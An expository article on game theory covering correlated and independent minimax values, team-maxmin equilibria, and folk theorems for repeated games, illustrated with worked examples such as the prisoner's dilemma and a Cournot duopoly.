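Suppose instead that players 2 and 3 both see a random signal before they act, and player 1 does not. The signal can be a pair of actions, one for each opponent, so the opponents can now play any distribution over pairs. These distributions form a convex set, because a mixture of two distributions is again a distribution. The *correlated minimax value* is the lowest payoff these opponents can hold player 1 to when player 1 best-responds, and it always equals player 1's maximin value.

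The proof works for any number of opponents. Draw up a table with one row for each action of player 1 and one column for each combination of the others' actions, and fill in player 1's payoffs. Then imagine a single column player who picks the column. By von Neumann's theorem,

max over mixed strategies x of [ min over columns c of u(x, c) ] = min over distributions y of [ max over rows a of u(a, y) ].

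A distribution over columns is a correlated strategy of the opponents, so the right side is the correlated minimax value. The left side is player 1's maximin value. Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that this value is the same whether or not the opponents can correlate, since opponents who already know player 1's mixture don't need to randomize.

Punishers with more strategies to choose from can never do worse, which puts all the values in order:

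pure maximin ≤ maximin = correlated minimax ≤ independent minimax ≤ pure minimax.

With only one opponent, every distribution over columns is an ordinary mixed strategy, so the correlated and independent values coincide.

Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, describes how opponents might get such a signal. They meet in secret before the game, put several joint plans in separate envelopes, and pick one envelope at random just before play. They need not be in contact at that point. A common clock is enough, because each of them can use the time to seed the same random number generator. (Player 1 can read a clock too, so the recipe has to stay secret.)

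### Two punishers who have to agree

A game with three players and two actions each is enough to separate the values. It belongs to a class that Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, in *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values*, analyse. Each player picks 1 or 2. Player 1 gets 0 if both opponents pick the same number as player 1, and gets 1 otherwise:

| Player 1's choice | against (1, 1) | against (1, 2) | against (2, 1) | against (2, 2) |
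|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If players cannot randomize, the two values differ as much as possible. When player 1 chooses a number first, both opponents can copy it, so the pure maximin value is 0. When the opponents choose first, player 1 can pick a number that at least one of them did not choose, so the pure minimax value is 1.

Suppose player 1 picks 1 with probability x. The expected payoff is 1 − x against (1, 1), x against (2, 2), and 1 against the other two pairs. The smaller of x and 1 − x is largest when x = 1/2, so the maximin value is 1/2. Opponents who share a fair coin that player 1 cannot see can hold player 1 to 1/2 by playing (1, 1) on heads and (2, 2) on tails, because either number then yields an expected payoff of 1/2.

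If the opponents mix independently, player 1 gets 1 − pq from picking 1 and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) from picking 2. Two private fair coins make both payoffs 3/4. To show that the opponents cannot do better, we can use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which for non-negative numbers gives

√(ac) + √(bd) ≤ √(a + b) · √(c + d).

With a = p, b = 1 − p, c = q and d = 1 − q, the right side is 1, so

√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) ≤ 1.

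At least one of the two square roots is therefore at most 1/2, so the product under it is at most 1/4. Player 1 gets at least 3/4 by picking the corresponding number, so the independent minimax value is 3/4.

Two private coins disagree half the time, and player 1 gets 1 whenever they do. The shape of the payoff also explains the failure. The pairs (p, q) fill a square, which is convex, and the payoff is linear in p for fixed q and in q for fixed p. But if player 1 tosses a fair coin, the expected payoff is 1/2 when p and q are both 0 or both 1, and 3/4 at the midpoint between these corners. The payoff is therefore not even quasi-convex in p and q together, so Sion's theorem does not apply either.

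Hansen and colleagues work out every three-player game in which player 1 has two actions and can get only 0 or 1, however many actions the opponents have. If one of player 1's actions always yields 1, the minimax value is 1. If the opponents have a pair of actions that leaves player 1 with 0 whatever they play, the minimax value is 0. In all other games, player 1 can guarantee at least 1/2 by playing each action with probability 1/2. If one opponent in such a game has an action that lets the other play matching pennies against player 1, the minimax value is 1/2. Otherwise, each opposing action can help punish only one of player 1's two actions, so the opponents have to agree on which one to target, and the minimax value is 3/4. The maximin value is 1/2 in this last case, a gap of 1/4, and equals the minimax value in all the others.

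### How large the gap can be

A third action for player 1 makes less tidy numbers possible. In another game from Hansen and colleagues, action A pays player 1 only if both opponents pick 1, action B pays if player 2 picks 2, and action C pays if player 3 picks 2:

| Player 1's choice | against (1, 1) | against (1, 2) | against (2, 1) | against (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
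| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the opponents share a signal hidden from player 1, they can play (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1) with probability 1/3 each, and each of player 1's actions then yields an expected payoff of 1/3. Player 1 can guarantee 1/3 by mixing A, B and C equally, so the maximin and correlated minimax values are both 1/3.

Independent opponents cannot use both (1, 2) and (2, 1) without sometimes landing on (2, 2), where two of player 1's actions pay. Their mixtures give player 1 pq from A, 1 − p from B and 1 − q from C. Let v be the highest of the three. Then p and q are both at least 1 − v, so v ≥ pq ≥ (1 − v)², which is the same as

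v² − 3v + 1 ≤ 0.

The smallest v that satisfies this is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382, and the opponents reach it with p = q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. So the minimax value is irrational even though every payoff is 0 or 1, which cannot happen in a finite two-player game with rational payoffs. This irrationality may partly explain why the independent minimax value is harder to compute than the correlated one.

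*The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2019) bounds how much punishers lose by mixing independently. Suppose that player 1's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that two punishers have m actions each, and that their best correlated punishment, P, holds player 1 to c. Imitating P by having each punisher mix independently, with their own action frequencies from P, can fail badly. For example, if P puts probability 99/100 on (1, 1) and 1/100 on (2, 2), the imitation produces (2, 2) with probability only 1/10,000, and player 1 can exploit that.

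Schulman and Vazirani use square roots of the frequencies instead. If an action has frequency f in P, the punisher plays it with probability at least √(f/m). These minimum probabilities add up to at most 1, again by Cauchy–Schwarz, so such a mixture exists. The pair (i, j) then has probability at least √(f(i)g(j))/m, where f and g are the two punishers' frequencies. Neither f(i) nor g(j) can be smaller than P(i, j), so every pair keeps at least 1/m of its probability under P. The independent punishment therefore acts like P with weight 1/m, and in the remaining cases player 1 gets at most 1. This gives

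independent minimax ≤ c/m + (1 − 1/m).

In the matching game, c = 1/2 and m = 2, so the bound is 3/4, exactly the value found above.

For k punishers, the weight 1/m becomes 1/m^(k−1), so the potential loss grows quickly with their number. If k punishers must all match player 1's number, the independent minimax value is 1 − 1/2^k, while the correlated value stays at 1/2. Ten such punishers can halve player 1's payoff if they share a secret, but without one they cannot reduce it by even a thousandth.

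The loss from playing without correlation is especially large in games that depend entirely on unanimity, though. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) measured the loss in randomly generated games as the ratio of a team's value with correlation to its value without. For three-player games, the ratio settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, compared with 2 in the matching game. In models of price competition between firms (Bertrand oligopoly), however, correlation seemed to matter more as the number of actions increased.

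### The independent value as an equilibrium payoff

So far the independent minimax value has depended on the assumption that the opponents announce their mixtures and player 1 replies. In *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, von Stengel and Koller (1997) showed that it is also an equilibrium payoff when the opponents' only aim is to hurt player 1. They study zero-sum games between one adversary and a team whose members all receive the same payoff. The members may plan together beforehand but must mix independently. A *team-maxmin strategy* is a combination of such mixtures that guarantees the team as much as possible. When player 1 is the adversary, a team-maxmin strategy is a punishment that holds player 1 to the independent minimax value.

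They prove that every team-maxmin strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium, and that no equilibrium is better for the team. None is better because the adversary gets at least its minimax value in every Nash equilibrium, and the team loses whatever the adversary gains.

For the first half, the adversary needs one strategy against which no team member gains by switching alone. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) finds this strategy with an auxiliary two-player game. The team side proposes a new mixed strategy for every member, and its payoff is the sum of what the team would get from each member switching alone. This sum contains no products of different members' new strategies, so the minimax theorem applies.

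The original team-maxmin mixtures must be optimal in this auxiliary game. If other mixtures guaranteed a larger sum, all members could move a small fraction ε of the way towards them at once. The team's guarantee would rise by ε times the improvement in the sum, apart from an error of order ε² from several members moving together. For small enough ε, the team would guarantee more than the maximum it can guarantee, which is impossible. The adversary's optimal strategy in the auxiliary game therefore gives no member a reason to switch, and it is also a best response to the team.

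In the matching game, all three players toss fair coins in the team-maxmin equilibrium, and player 1 gets 3/4. Player 1's own coin guarantees only 1/2, because opponents who both switched to playing 1 would match it half the time. But a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one player at a time, and an opponent who switches alone gains nothing. Player 1 gets the extra 1/4 only because the opponents cannot switch together.

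That inability can hurt the opponents even more. If both pick 1 and player 1 picks 2, player 1 gets 1, and neither opponent can do better by changing their choice alone, so this is an equilibrium too. Gossner and Hörner (2006), in *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game*, present the same game as a story about two lovers trying to meet at a bridge or a cottage while a duenna tries to stop them. They call the mixed equilibrium the only one, but overlook the case in which the lovers and the duenna all go to the bridge.

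### Which value makes a payoff individually rational

Fudenberg and Maskin observe in a footnote to their definition of the minimax value that, in games with three or more players, the others may be able to push one player's payoff lower by using a correlated strategy whose signal that player does not see. They exclude such strategies "in keeping with the rest of the literature on repeated games".

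There is a better reason than custom to assume that opponents mix independently in the games Fudenberg and Maskin study, where everyone sees all past actions. Gossner and Hörner explain that the players then always have the same information, so the opponents' next actions are independent given what player 1 knows. The public signal that Fudenberg and Maskin allow doesn't change this, because player 1 sees it too and can respond to whatever independent mixtures follow it.

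In the repeated matching game, an average of 0.6 for player 1 is individually rational under the maximin definition, but no equilibrium can give player 1 that average if the opponents have no hidden signal. With three or more players, the maximin definition in effect assumes that the others can secretly correlate their actions. If they can, it is the right definition, and the definition that assumes independent play wrongly rules out payoffs between 1/2 and 3/4.

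Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, define the minimax value with correlated punishers. They also describe it as the highest payoff that a player can guarantee, which is correct for correlated punishers but would be wrong for independent ones. The players in their model are computationally bounded and can agree on a secret by exchanging encrypted messages through their moves in the game.

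In other settings, independence is the natural assumption. Schulman and Vazirani mention a model of evolution in which a species is a team, its genes are the players, and the frequencies of gene variants are independent across genes. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reports that research on team games has nevertheless moved towards teams that correlate their strategies in advance, though the paper itself uses ordinary Nash equilibrium.

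Gossner and Hörner define a player's individually rational payoff as the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player in the repeated game, and they ask when this equals the independent minimax value. This seems sounder than choosing between the two values by definition, because the answer depends on who sees what as well as on the stage game's payoffs. For instance, private signals about past actions can give the punishers the secret they need to correlate their actions. A harsher punishment can be useful even if nobody carries it out because, as they note, it may help to support efficient outcomes.

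## The folk theorem for Nash equilibrium

If everyone sees all past actions and players mix independently, every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game gives each player at least their minimax value. The folk theorem is nearly the converse, since it shows that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give everyone more than their minimax value.

### Why no equilibrium pays less than the minimax value

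In an equilibrium of the repeated game, a player with minimax value m knows the others' strategies. After any history, these strategies give each opponent a mixture for the next round. The opponents have seen exactly what the player has seen, so no hidden signal links their random choices. The player therefore faces an independent mixture, and a best response earns at least m in that round.

This response may provoke the opponents, but whatever they do in the next round is again an independent mixture, and a best response to it also earns at least m. A player who best responds each round without regard to later rounds therefore gets at least m in every round, and so on average. The equilibrium strategy must do at least as well. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) use this argument for discounted payoffs in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*. Sorin (1992) extends it to long-run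 averages in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, using a version of the law of large numbers.

The player must adjust the response whenever the opponents change their mixtures. Repeating one cautious mixture guarantees only the maximin value, which in the three-player matching game is 1/2, compared with a minimax value of 3/4. Manea (2016) warns in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* that the argument fails if the opponents share information hidden from the player.

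### Punishing a lone deviator for ever

For the other direction, choose feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax value, and suppose for now that a single combination of actions produces them. Everyone plays their part in this combination until one player departs from it alone. From the next round on, the others hold that player to the minimax value for ever, and the deviator best-responds. If several players depart in the same round, everyone ignores it. (Sorin's version punishes the first of them in some fixed order. Either rule works, because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one player at a time.)

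Let v be a player's agreed payoff and d the highest payoff this player can get in one round by deviating while the others keep to the agreement. A deviator gets at most d once and m in every later round, which averages (1 − δ)d + δm. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good if

v ≥ (1 − δ)d + δm,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (d − v)/(d − m).

Since v is greater than m, the right side is less than 1, so a sufficiently patient player has no reason to deviate. Each player has a different threshold, and δ has to reach the highest one. This proves the theorem for payoffs from a single combination of actions.

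In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 5, 0 and 1, mutual cooperation has d = 5, v = 3 and m = 1, so the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. This matches the earlier calculation that 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round averages 5 − 4δ, which exceeds 3 exactly when δ is below 1/2. One can also interpret δ as the probability of another round, as in *General properties of long-run supergames* (Renault and Tomala, 2011). Cooperation is then just possible if a fair coin decides after each round whether the game continues.

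No other threat would lower this threshold. A deviator can always get an average of at least m from the next round on, so permanent punishment at m is the harshest future that the others can threaten. Fudenberg and Maskin note in their 1990 paper that this threat can therefore enforce any path of play that arises in some Nash equilibrium. Prisoners with δ below 1/2 cannot sustain permanent mutual cooperation with any strategies.

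The punishment may require the punishers to mix, and nobody can see whether they do. This is not a problem for Nash equilibrium, because a player who considers deviating takes the others' strategies as given, including the mixtures they would use to punish. If nobody deviates, the punishment never begins, so the equilibrium doesn't require the punishers to be willing to mix. Their willingness matters only if the threats have to be credible.

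### Reaching an average of several outcomes

Many feasible payoffs are averages that no single combination of actions produces. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the players can use a public coin toss in each round to choose between (5, 0) and (0, 5), for an average of 2.5 each. Everyone sees the coin, so everyone knows what each player was supposed to do and can still detect a deviation. If the players tossed private coins instead, they could not tell whether an opponent had deviated or the toss had been unlucky.

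Once the agreed outcome varies, the players need a separate check for each round. Suppose a player is due u this round and could get d by deviating, and let w be the player's average payoff from the next round on if everyone conforms. The player conforms if

(1 − δ)u + δw ≥ (1 − δ)d + δm.

With the public coin, a player is tempted to deviate when the coin selects the outcome in which that player cooperates and the other defects. The cooperating player gets u = 0 but could get d = 1 by defecting, and w is 2.5. The condition becomes 2.5δ ≥ (1 − δ) + δ, so δ must be at least 2/5. The other player is already best-responding, so has nothing to gain by deviating.

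Alternating between the two outcomes doesn't require a coin, and it works with even less patient players. The player who gets 0 in this round is sure of 5 in the next, and from then on averages 5/(1 + δ). Conforming is worthwhile if 5δ/(1 + δ) ≥ 1, so the threshold falls to 1/4. Two players with δ = 0.3 can therefore take turns exploiting each other, although they are too impatient to cooperate in every round. A formula in Sorin (1986), *On Repeated Games with Complete Information*, implies that below 1/4 the only equilibrium payoff in this game is 1 for each player.

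Discounting favors the player who exploits first, who averages 5/(1 + δ) while the other averages 5δ/(1 + δ). These averages are 4 and 1 when δ = 1/4, and about 2.63 and 2.37 when δ = 0.9. A simple rotation therefore only approximates the intended average, but the error shrinks as the players become more patient.

Players can often achieve a payoff exactly, not just approximately. Suppose two players each choose 1 or 2. If both choose 1, the first player gets 1. If both choose 2, the second player gets 1. Otherwise neither gets anything. When δ = 1/2, the rounds have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the players can divide the total of 1 in any proportion. They write the first player's share in binary, and each digit determines who wins the corresponding round, with a 1 meaning the first player and a 0 the second. A share of 1/3 is 0.010101… in binary, so the first player wins the even-numbered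 rounds.

If δ is below 1/2, an equal division is impossible without a public signal, because the first round alone carries more than half of the total weight. At δ = 1/3 the efficient divisions form the Cantor set, which contains no interval. Sorin proved in 1986 that N players can reach every feasible payoff exactly, without a public signal, if δ is at least 1 − 1/N. A version of the matching game above with N players and N numbers shows that no smaller threshold works in general.

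Even if a sequence of outcomes gives the right average, a player may want to deviate partway through. Suppose that two prisoners aim for (4, 1.5), halfway between (3, 3) and (5, 0), by playing each outcome for 100 rounds in turn. At δ = 0.9, the second player's average payoff from the start of a run of (5, 0) is almost 0, so that player would rather defect and get at least 1. Alternating every round avoids this problem. A lemma that Fudenberg and Maskin cite in their 1990 paper shows that, for δ close enough to 1, the players can always order the outcomes so that the average equals the target exactly and the average from any later round on stays within a chosen distance of it.

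Assuming a public signal is therefore mostly a convenience when players are patient, but it is not entirely harmless. Players can use the signal to choose between two equilibria before the first round, which makes the set of equilibrium payoffs convex. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, cite Yamamoto's (2010) result that without the signal the set may not be convex and may lose some payoffs when δ rises. They also point out that firms that communicate to set up a shared lottery could break antitrust law. They contribute a method for calculating how patient the players must be for a given target, which Fudenberg and Maskin's 1991 proof does not provide. They note that repetition is a much more believable explanation for cooperation if the required discount factor is 0.7 rather than 0.9999.

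The players' discount factors may also differ, and trading payoffs over time can then give them averages outside the feasible set. In the game with a total of 1 to divide, let the first player be impatient, with δ = 0.5, and the second patient, with δ = 0.9. If the first player wins the first round and the second player wins all the others, their averages are 0.5 and 0.9, which add up to 1.4. Compared with an equal division by a public coin, the second player does better and the first does equally well.

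### A sudden jump at the threshold

Sorin's 1986 paper also shows that equilibria can appear abruptly as the discount factor rises. In his prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 4 instead of 3, and the other payoffs are still 5, 0 and 1. The threshold formula gives (5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = 1/4. When the discount factor is below 1/4, the only equilibrium payoff is (1, 1). At exactly 1/4, the equilibrium payoffs fill the whole square in which each player gets between 1 and 4, and two line segments from its corners to (19/4, 1) and (1, 19/4).

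To reach a payoff inside the square, both players randomise in the first round. If they choose the same action, they repeat it for ever. If only one defects, they take turns exploiting each other, and the one who defected is exploited first. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 4 now and an average of 4 later, while defecting yields 5 now and an average of 1 later. With a weight of 3/4 on the first round and 1/4 on later rounds, both come to 4. Against a defector, both choices come to 1. Each player is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and their payoff depends only on how likely the other is to cooperate in the first round.

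### Why everyone must get more than the minimax value

If v equals m and the player has something to gain by deviating, the threshold formula gives 1, which no discount factor below 1 can reach. Some payoffs on the boundary are still possible in equilibrium. For example, at δ = 1/4, a player who is exploited at first gets an average payoff of exactly 1 and conforms because later rounds are better. Sometimes, however, no better later rounds are possible.

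Forges, Mertens and Neyman (1986), in *A counterexample to the folk theorem with discounting*, found a game of this kind. Player 1 picks the row and player 2 the column, while player 3 makes no decision and only collects a payoff. The payoffs are in the order of the players:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

Players 1 and 2 play matching pennies for a total of 1, so each has a minimax value of 1/2. Player 3's minimax value is 0. The payoffs (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) are feasible and individually rational. The players could produce them by alternating between Bottom–Right and Top–Right, or by using a public coin to choose between the two.

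No discounted equilibrium gives these payoffs, however patient the players are. After any history that can occur in equilibrium, players 1 and 2 must each expect at least 1/2 from then on, and since they share a total of 1, each expects exactly 1/2. So neither can promise the other a better future or threaten a worse one. If either could gain in some round by deviating, that player would take the gain and still average at least 1/2 afterwards. They must therefore play the matching pennies equilibrium in every round, each tossing a private fair coin, which produces Bottom–Right a quarter of the time. The only equilibrium payoffs are (1/2, 1/2, 1/4), although player 3 could get anything from 0 to 1/2 in the individually rational set.

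This example contradicts a lemma in Sorin's 1986 paper, which states that the discounted equilibrium payoffs always converge to the feasible, individually rational ones as δ approaches 1. A note added in proof supplies the missing condition. Sorin's 1992 version of the result holds if there are only two players or if some feasible payoffs give every player more than their minimax value. The condition on payoffs is unnecessary with two players because, when it fails, either the pair of minimax values is the only individually rational payoff or only one player can profitably deviate.

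The problem also disappears if the players do not discount and care only about their long-run average payoff. A gain in one round then does not change the average, so a punishment is enough even if it leaves the deviator no worse off. Every feasible payoff that gives each player *at least* their minimax value is therefore an equilibrium payoff, including (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) in the example.

This version of the theorem permits some very odd equilibria. Sorin mentions players who are friendly only in prime-numbered rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, this plan is an equilibrium without discounting, but both players average only 1 because primes become so rare. With discounting, it is not an equilibrium for any δ. Gaps between primes can be arbitrarily long, and before a long enough gap, all future cooperation is worth less than the immediate gain from one defection.

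### From folklore to Friedman's theorem

The version without discounting is the original folk theorem. Renault and Tomala quote Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1981 that the profession had known the result for at least 15 or 20 years but that "its authorship is obscure". Game theorists usually date it to the 1950s. (Roger Myerson has proposed the more descriptive name "general feasibility theorem".)

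The economist Thomas Schelling had described the central idea informally by 1956. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), he observed that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy the trust needed for future agreements, which are worth more than the immediate gain from cheating. He added that people who will never meet again can sometimes create the same incentive by dividing one large bargain into a series of small ones. Game theory was not yet advanced enough for him to state these ideas precisely or prove them.

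An early theorem for players who do discount came from Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. Friedman's players respond to a deviation by returning for ever to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. If that equilibrium pays a player e, the same calculation as before gives the threshold

δ ≥ (d − v)/(d − e),

provided that v is greater than e. A stage-game equilibrium never pays less than the minimax value, so e is at least m. Friedman's punishment is therefore no harsher than permanent minimaxing, and usually milder. It needs more patient players, and it cannot sustain payoffs at which someone gets less than e.

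In return, the threat of punishment is credible, because no player can gain by deviating once play has returned to the stage-game equilibrium for good. These strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin remark that Friedman was explicitly concerned only with Nash equilibrium, so his theorem was stronger than he had claimed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the two kinds of punishment are the same, because mutual defection is the stage-game equilibrium and holds both players to their minimax values. Manea notes that Friedman's theorem covers every feasible, strictly individually rational payoff in any game with such an equilibrium. In other games, the difference between e and m can matter a great deal.

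### Two firms in one market

Suppose two firms sell the same product and choose their quantities at the same time. If the total quantity is Q, the price is 15 − Q, and each unit costs 3 to make. A firm that produces q while its rival produces r earns

q(15 − q − r − 3) = q(12 − r − q).

Its best response is q = (12 − r)/2, which earns a profit of q². In equilibrium both firms best-respond, so each produces 4 units and earns 16. If they instead split the monopoly output equally, each would produce 3 units and earn 18.

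The outcome is different if one firm can commit to a quantity before the other chooses, an arrangement named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader knows that if it produces q, the follower will produce (12 − q)/2. The leader therefore earns q(12 − q)/2, which is highest at q = 6. The follower then produces 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9.

The minimax value is 0 for both firms. A firm can always avoid a loss by producing nothing, but it cannot make a profit if its rival produces 12 units, because any further unit pushes the price below cost.

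| Outcome | Quantities | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| **Stage-game equilibrium** | 4, 4 | 16, 16 |
| **Shared monopoly** | 3, 3 | 18, 18 |
| **Leader and follower** | 6, 3 | 18, 9 |
| **First firm minimaxed** | 0, 12 | 0, 0 |

Now suppose the firms choose simultaneously in every round, neither can commit, and they try to sustain profits of 18 and 9. The "leader" is now just the firm that the agreement favours. It would like to cut its output from 6 units to 4.5, its best response to the follower's 3 units, because that would raise its profit from 18 to 20.25. The follower is already best-responding to 6 units, so it cannot gain within a single round.

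Friedman's threat would deter the leader from deviating if δ is at least (20.25 − 18)/(20.25 − 16), or about 0.53. But it gives the follower a reason to deviate, since the punishment would raise the follower's profit from 9 to 16. The follower could produce 2.9 units instead of 3, lose 0.01 in that round, and earn 16 in every later round. The stage game has no other equilibrium to use as a threat, so Friedman's method cannot sustain the outcome at any discount factor. Fudenberg and Maskin give the leader-and-follower outcome as an example of one the theorem does not cover.

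The minimax threat works on both firms. The follower would now lose its 9 for ever by deviating, and gain nothing at once. The leader's threshold is

(20.25 − 18)/(20.25 − 0) = 1/9,

or about 0.11, so even quite impatient firms could keep to this agreement. The harsher threat also helps with outcomes that Friedman's theorem does cover. Each firm in the shared monopoly faces the same temptation as the leader, so returning to the stage-game equilibrium requires a discount factor of about 0.53, and minimaxing again requires only 0.11.

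More patient firms could sustain a much more unequal agreement. If they produce 35/6 and 1/6 units, they split the full monopoly profit of 36 into 35 and 1. The second firm could earn about 9.5 for one round by producing more, but the prospect of earning nothing afterwards deters it if δ is at least about 0.9.

All these agreements depend on a punishment that reduces the punisher's own profit. To hold the leader to 0, the follower has to produce 12 units and sell them at their unit cost of 3, so it gives up the 9 per round that it earned under the agreement. If the leader responds by producing nothing, the follower could cut its output to 6 and earn 36 in that round. The agreement is still a Nash equilibrium because the leader takes the follower's threat as given and so never deviates. A leader who considered what the follower would actually do after a deviation might not be deterred.

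## Credible punishment with two players

The follower's threat to flood the market for ever is empty, because carrying it out would only cost the follower money. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories that nobody expects to occur.

Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, use a game in which one of the players has to pay for punishing the other:

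| | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Each player's minimax value is 1, and they want to sustain (A, A), which gives payoffs of 2 and 3. The column player can get 5 by switching to D. The row player can hold the column player to 1 by choosing D, but D gives the row player 0, while A always gives at least 1. A row player who punished forever would therefore lose at least 1 in every round, with no later gain.

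### Punishing for a limited time

The punishment doesn't need to last forever. The column player gains 2 by deviating and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so two rounds are enough to outweigh the gain. The players can then return to A against A. Whether the row player will carry out those two rounds depends on how players compare infinite streams of payoffs.

Without discounting, the sum of an endless stream may be infinite, so theorists compare streams by what happens over the first T rounds as T grows. Take two streams u(t) and w(t). Under the *limit of means*, a player prefers the first if there is some ε > 0 such that

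(1/T) Σ (u(t) − w(t)) > ε

for all but finitely many T, where the sum runs over the first T rounds. The *overtaking criterion* drops the factor 1/T, so it compares running totals instead of running averages. These examples, adapted from Osborne and Rubinstein, separate the criteria:

| First stream | Second stream | Discounting | Overtaking | Limit of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0, 0, … | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | prefers first | indifferent | indifferent |
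| −1, 2, 0, 0, … | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | prefers first if δ > 1/2 | prefers first | indifferent |
| 22 zeros, then 1 for ever | 1, 0, 0, 0, … | prefers second if δ ≤ 0.9 | prefers first | prefers first |

Under the limit of means, payoffs in any finite number of rounds make no difference. Osborne and Rubinstein admit that this may seem strange, but suggest that people in nationalist struggles do value the long run far above the short run. The criterion also leaves some streams unranked, according to the lecture notes *Repeated Games*. If a player gets 1 for one round, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, the running average keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3, and the stream is neither better nor worse than a constant 1/2.

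In the game above, a row player who punishes gets 0, 0, 2, 2, …, while one who plays A instead gets 1, 1, 2, 2, …. The two streams have the same long-run average, so under the limit of means the row player has no reason to skip the punishment.

This is the idea behind the first folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibrium. For any number of players who care only about their long-run average payoffs, every feasible payoff combination that gives each player more than their minimax value is a subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff. Aumann and Shapley (1994), in *Long-term competition*, and Rubinstein (1994), in *Equilibrium in Supergames*, discovered the theorem at the same time, long before those publication dates. Rubinstein's paper comes from a master's thesis of 1975–76. Aumann and Shapley were interested in long-running rivalry between nations.

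In the proof, the others minimax a deviator just long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, then return to the agreed path. The players therefore get the agreed averages after every history. Each punishment has to cancel the gain because a player who could deviate repeatedly and keep the gains would raise their average. Sorin gives a version that also covers payoffs equal to the minimax value. If a player deviates in round n, the others punish until that player's average is within 1/n of the agreed one.

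### Punishing the punisher

Under the overtaking criterion, the row player would rather skip the punishment, because the running total of 1, 1, 2, 2, … is 2 higher than that of 0, 0, 2, 2, … from the second round on. The same preference holds with discounting. The row player must therefore also face a threat, and Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in supergames with the overtaking criterion*, extended the theorem to this criterion. If a player fails to punish, the others minimax that player for long enough to make the failure unprofitable. Anyone who fails to take part becomes the next target, and so on.

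Only a short chain of threats is needed in this game, because the column player benefits from punishing. To hold the row player to 1, the column player chooses D, the row player's best response is A, and the column player gets 5. The pair (A, D) is an equilibrium of the stage game, so the players can repeat it forever without further threats.

The arrangement also works with discounting. The row player's average discounted payoff from the start of the punishment is 2δ² if it punishes for two rounds and 1 if it refuses, so it punishes if δ is at least about 0.71. The column player has no reason to deviate from the agreement if 2 ≤ 2δ + 2δ², which holds when δ is at least about 0.62.

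Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) describe a class of games where threats alone are enough, provided that the punishments are pure strategies. In these games, every player gets more than their own minimax value while minimaxing anyone else. A punisher who refuses to punish gains for at most one round and then becomes the target, so patient players prefer to punish. Many games don't meet this condition, and in some of them the chain of threats fails.

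### When punishing hurts more than being punished

The second example in Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 paper is a game of this kind:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **D** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player always does better by playing C. Playing D holds the opponent to 0, so both minimax values are 0. But when one player punishes with D and the other replies with C, the punished player gets 0 and the punisher gets −2.

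Suppose the players aim for a payoff of 0.5 each, using a public coin that selects C against C with probability 3/4 and D against D with probability 1/4. These payoffs are feasible and exceed the minimax values, so a full folk theorem has to cover them, even though both players would do better by always choosing C. Friedman's theorem does not cover them, because the only equilibrium of the stage game already gives each player 1.

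When the coin selects D against D, a player can gain 1 by choosing C. Each round of punishment then lowers that player's payoff by 0.5 on average, so without discounting, three rounds are enough to outweigh the gain. But the punisher gets −2 in each of these rounds and would get 1 at once by refusing. To deter refusal, the other player has to threaten a punishment of 17 rounds. A player who has to punish for 17 rounds must in turn be threatened with 87, and one who has to punish for 87 must be threatened with 437. Each punishment is about five times as long as the one before, which is not a problem if the players don't discount.

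With discounting, even an endless punishment has only a limited effect. A punishment of t rounds takes up a share s = 1 − δ^t of the total weight of all rounds from its start on. A player who carries it out averages

−2s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 − 2.5s.

A player who refuses gets 1 now, then 0 during a new punishment with share s′, and 0.5 on average after that. This comes to

(1 − δ) + 0.5δ(1 − s′).

Carrying out the punishment is at least as good as refusing if

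s′ ≥ (5s + 1 − δ)/δ.

So the share has to grow more than fivefold at each step, but it can never exceed 1. The chain must therefore break after finitely many steps, whatever the discount factor. The shortest punishments that work are as follows, in rounds:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No discounting** | 3 | 17 | 87 | 437 | 2,187 |
| **δ = 0.999** | 3 | 17 | 90 | 566 | impossible |
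| **δ = 0.99** | 3 | 18 | 187 | impossible | |
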